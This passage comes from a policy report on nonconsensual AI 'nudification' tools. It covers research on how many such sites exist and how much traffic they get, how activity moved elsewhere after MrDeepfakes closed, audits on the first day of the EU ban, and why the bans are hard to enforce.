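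Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face with explicit file names for making pornographic pictures of female celebrities, which plainly violated the site's policy. The policy's existing definition already covered these models, so a better one would not have helped.

General image editors are a harder case. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* reports that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Seven undressed a woman in response to a plain six-word prompt, and only 3 percent of all the tools the group audited had any moderation. A rule based on propensity could remove such an editor, but a ban on likenesses or a purpose test would not, because the editor depicts nobody in particular and may have no suspicious label.

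### How many people use nudification sites?

The most recent count, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), found 181 websites where people could upload a picture of a real person and make a nude image or video from it. Researchers found the sites using ordinary search engines. Together the sites had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and the most popular had 9 million. All 181 appeared to be accessible from Britain on 1 April 2026, and only two checked that users were adults.

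Not all of these visitors made fake nude images of someone. The institute included general image editors, video generators and face-swapping tools that lacked adequate safeguards, and many people presumably used them for other purposes. Someone who visited three sites may also have been counted three times. However, the search did not cover private groups or sites that search engines do not list.

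The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's earlier *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* examined 31 sites with almost 21 million visits in May 2025. Comparing the two totals would not give a reliable growth rate, because the later study covered nearly six times as many sites and its higher total could reflect a wider search as well as greater demand.

Most undressing sites offer a few free pictures and then charge as little as $1 for each additional one. Many display the logos of familiar payment companies but send customers to cryptocurrency services. Some accept Telegram Stars, the messaging app Telegram's currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. The pressure that changed Civitai's policy may therefore have less effect on sites that already collect money in other ways.

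Search engines have some influence over the market but don't control it. For the ten most visited sites, 52.4 percent of traffic came from people who went directly to the address, 25 percent from ordinary search results and 16.1 percent from links on other sites. Removing these sites from search results would therefore immediately affect at most about a quarter of visits. The eventual effect could be larger, since some direct visitors must have found the address through a search.

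The app stores seem to have acted when outsiders named specific apps. The institute searched both stores in March 2026 for terms developers commonly use to promote nudification and easily found such apps. When it repeated the searches in June, the apps no longer appeared.

Developers can get round platform rules by hiding what an app does. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) mentions a WIRED investigation into more than 400 apps and domains that posed as ordinary tools, such as pet photo and workout apps, and loaded sexual deepfake generators only under certain conditions. Apple removed 19 apps. A reviewer who opened one when those conditions weren't met would have seen nothing suspicious, so app stores would need to check how apps behave after approval as well as before.

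### What happened after one site closed

MrDeepfakes was one of the best-known websites for sharing sexual deepfakes. It closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. The stated reason was that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined whether the closure and the vote reduced activity elsewhere. They counted weekly posts between November 2024 and September 2025 on the message board 4chan and two other forums, which they did not name to avoid sending people there.

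The difficulty is knowing how many posts people would have made anyway. For each section of a forum that contained sexual deepfakes, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro constructed a "synthetic control", a weighted average of sections for ordinary pornography on the same forum. The estimated effect in week t is

Yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼXⱼₜ

where Yₜ is the number of posts in the deepfake section, Xⱼₜ is the number in ordinary section j, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. The researchers choose weights that make the average follow the deepfake section closely before the events. For example, suppose the control gives 60 percent of the weight to a section with 500 posts and 40 percent to one with 1,000. It predicts 700 posts. If the deepfake section has 900, the estimated effect is 200 extra posts.

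They then repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had been the one affected. When the deepfake section departs from its control more sharply than any of 26 others does from its own, it ranks first of 27, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037.

| Section | Average change in weekly posts | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
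| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

Activity on these forums did not collapse. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that it mainly moved from one platform to another. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86.1 percent asked someone to make a sexual deepfake, usually of a private person such as a classmate or colleague.

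The evidence that the law and the closure caused the increase is weaker. Activity on Website A began to rise in March, before either event. 4chan was offline for part of April. Its p-value of 0.100 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, though with only ten sections it could not have been lower. Website B had recently introduced its "AI-generated" label, which can also cover pictures of people who do not exist.

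A more general problem is that better image generators would increase deepfake posts without affecting ordinary pornography. The synthetic control estimate would then include that increase in the law's effect. The closure may even have slowed the growth of deepfakes without the study being able to detect it.

Migration from MrDeepfakes is also unlikely to explain all of Website A's growth. Website A gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than predicted, or roughly 2,560 over the 23 weeks studied, while MrDeepfakes only ever had 1,880 contributors. Some of the 2,560 may be people the study counted again after a two-month break, and others may have visited MrDeepfakes without posting. But a large share were probably new to posting this material.

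Earlier crackdowns provide some evidence that activity moves to other sites. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned a forum for deepfakes. In 2018, two large American sites for sex advertisements closed soon after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertising on foreign sites had increased significantly.

These cases provide little evidence of how a fully enforced law would work. The Take It Down Act did not require platforms to have a removal process until May 2026, eight months after the study ended, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of removals on any of the three forums. They measured the reaction to an announcement and one closure. They also studied forum posters, who may be more determined than someone who tries a free website once.

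### The first days of the EU ban

The EU ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Shultz and Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited sites were still accessible from both Germany and Italy that morning. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

The two researchers also uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to ten sites. None rejected it for its content. Eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main safeguard seemed to be a box where users confirmed they had consent. Shultz said the ban was so far "functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition", according to Bot Mutiny's report on WIRED's coverage of the audit.

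The test does not prove the sites broke the law, because the woman in the picture did not exist and the ban covers identifiable people. A site could have a filter that recognises real photographs and checks consent. This seems unlikely, since the main visible check is a box anyone can tick, but the researchers could not rule it out without uploading a real person's picture. Shultz and Mantzarlis suggest regulators either inspect how the sites process pictures or allow testing with photographs people have donated for it.

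An audit on the first day measures how well authorities had prepared, not the ban's eventual effect, because no regulator could have investigated a site for breaking the ban before it applied. But the result does show that the threat of a large fine was not enough to make most of these operators leave the European market. They had notice, since the EU adopted the ban in July and companies had until December to adapt (Koever, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

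National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and their readiness varies. Koever reports that Germany's telecommunications regulator, which now also supervises AI, received more than 40 new positions for this work. Belgium, Austria and Croatia had not yet appointed an authority, according to press reports cited by Bot Mutiny.

On the first day, the European Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, which help people find the tools, whether they had assessed the risks and how they were stopping nudification apps from spreading. These were requests for information, not accusations of a breach. The Commission made them under the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, so it can put pressure on a store or search engine without first finding the operator of an undressing site.

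### Why the tools stay available

Weak enforcement, operators in other countries and open weights that nobody can recall have kept these tools available. These problems need different remedies, and replacing a capability rule with a use rule or provider liability would solve only some of them.

Weak enforcement explains why the tools remained available where a company or regulator already had the power to act. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, concluded that the Netherlands had enough legal grounds to tackle online sexual violence. Meta had promised to act against advertisements for nudification apps, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 600 identical advertisements aimed at British users between April and July 2025. Two of the ten sites in the December audit had links to the EU, so distance alone does not excuse leaving those two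 online.

A use rule would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because users far outnumber operators. If 1 percent of October's 6.3 million European visits led to an illegal picture, police would have had 63,000 cases from ten sites in one month. Prosecutors could choose a few serious cases as a deterrent, but this would work only if potential offenders knew the law. *It Takes a Forum* quotes a 4chan user who thought in August 2025 that sexual deepfakes of celebrities were still legal in Britain, although sharing them without consent was already a crime.

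Provider liability depends less on a regulator's budget because victims can sue. People can also enforce the EU ban directly in court. However, a victim first has to learn which tool made the picture. Mai and colleagues note that people who share AI-generated images rarely disclose how they made them. Some developers add a watermark, a hidden signal, to a model's output. This could identify the model, but findings conflict on whether watermarks survive fine-tuning.

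Operators abroad make both bans and liability hard to enforce. Eight of the ten audited sites operate from outside the EU, and a company with no European staff or bank account may ignore a German fine or a court judgment. A use rule has an advantage because the person who uploads the photograph may live in the same country as the police. The police still have to identify that person, which is difficult if the site accepts cryptocurrency or offers the first pictures free.

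The most promising targets are the suppliers that these sites depend on. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* found that five of the leading sites used Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, and that people could log in to six of ten with a Google account. MrDeepfakes closed when a single supplier withdrew. An undressing site can look for another supplier, but switching takes time and the replacement may work less well. This approach can also cause collateral damage, as it did when payment companies acted against Civitai, so a regulator should name particular services and leave the supplier's lawful customers alone.

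If authorities close a website that uses a model with **open weights**, its successor can download the same files. At least two of the audited sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) finds that nudification on 4chan relies mainly on Stable Diffusion and Wan, which also have open weights.

A 2025 change to Stable Diffusion's terms made Civitai remove the models from its hosted generator, but the site could not delete copies on people's computers.

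A rule on use still applies to someone who runs an open-weight model at home, but the police will usually learn of the offence only if that person shares a picture or has their computer seized for another reason. Making the original developer liable would not recall old copies, though it could affect what developers release next. That could matter, because models of celebrities on Civitai increased sharply in August 2024, the month Flux came out, which suggests that better open models quickly led to more deepfake tools.

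Such liability could also discourage legitimate open research. Koever cites AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated systems, which warns that holding open-model developers responsible for every possible misuse would leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. Koever reads the EU rules as placing responsibility instead on whoever removed a model's safeguards, but the authorities would first have to find that person.

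Action against websites can still reduce misuse when model weights are open. Running a model at home requires suitable hardware and some technical knowledge, while an undressing site requires only an email address and a photograph. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up if the easy sites disappear, but an experienced forum user will not. The studies of displacement followed experienced users, so they may underestimate how much a well-enforced ban could deter everyone else.
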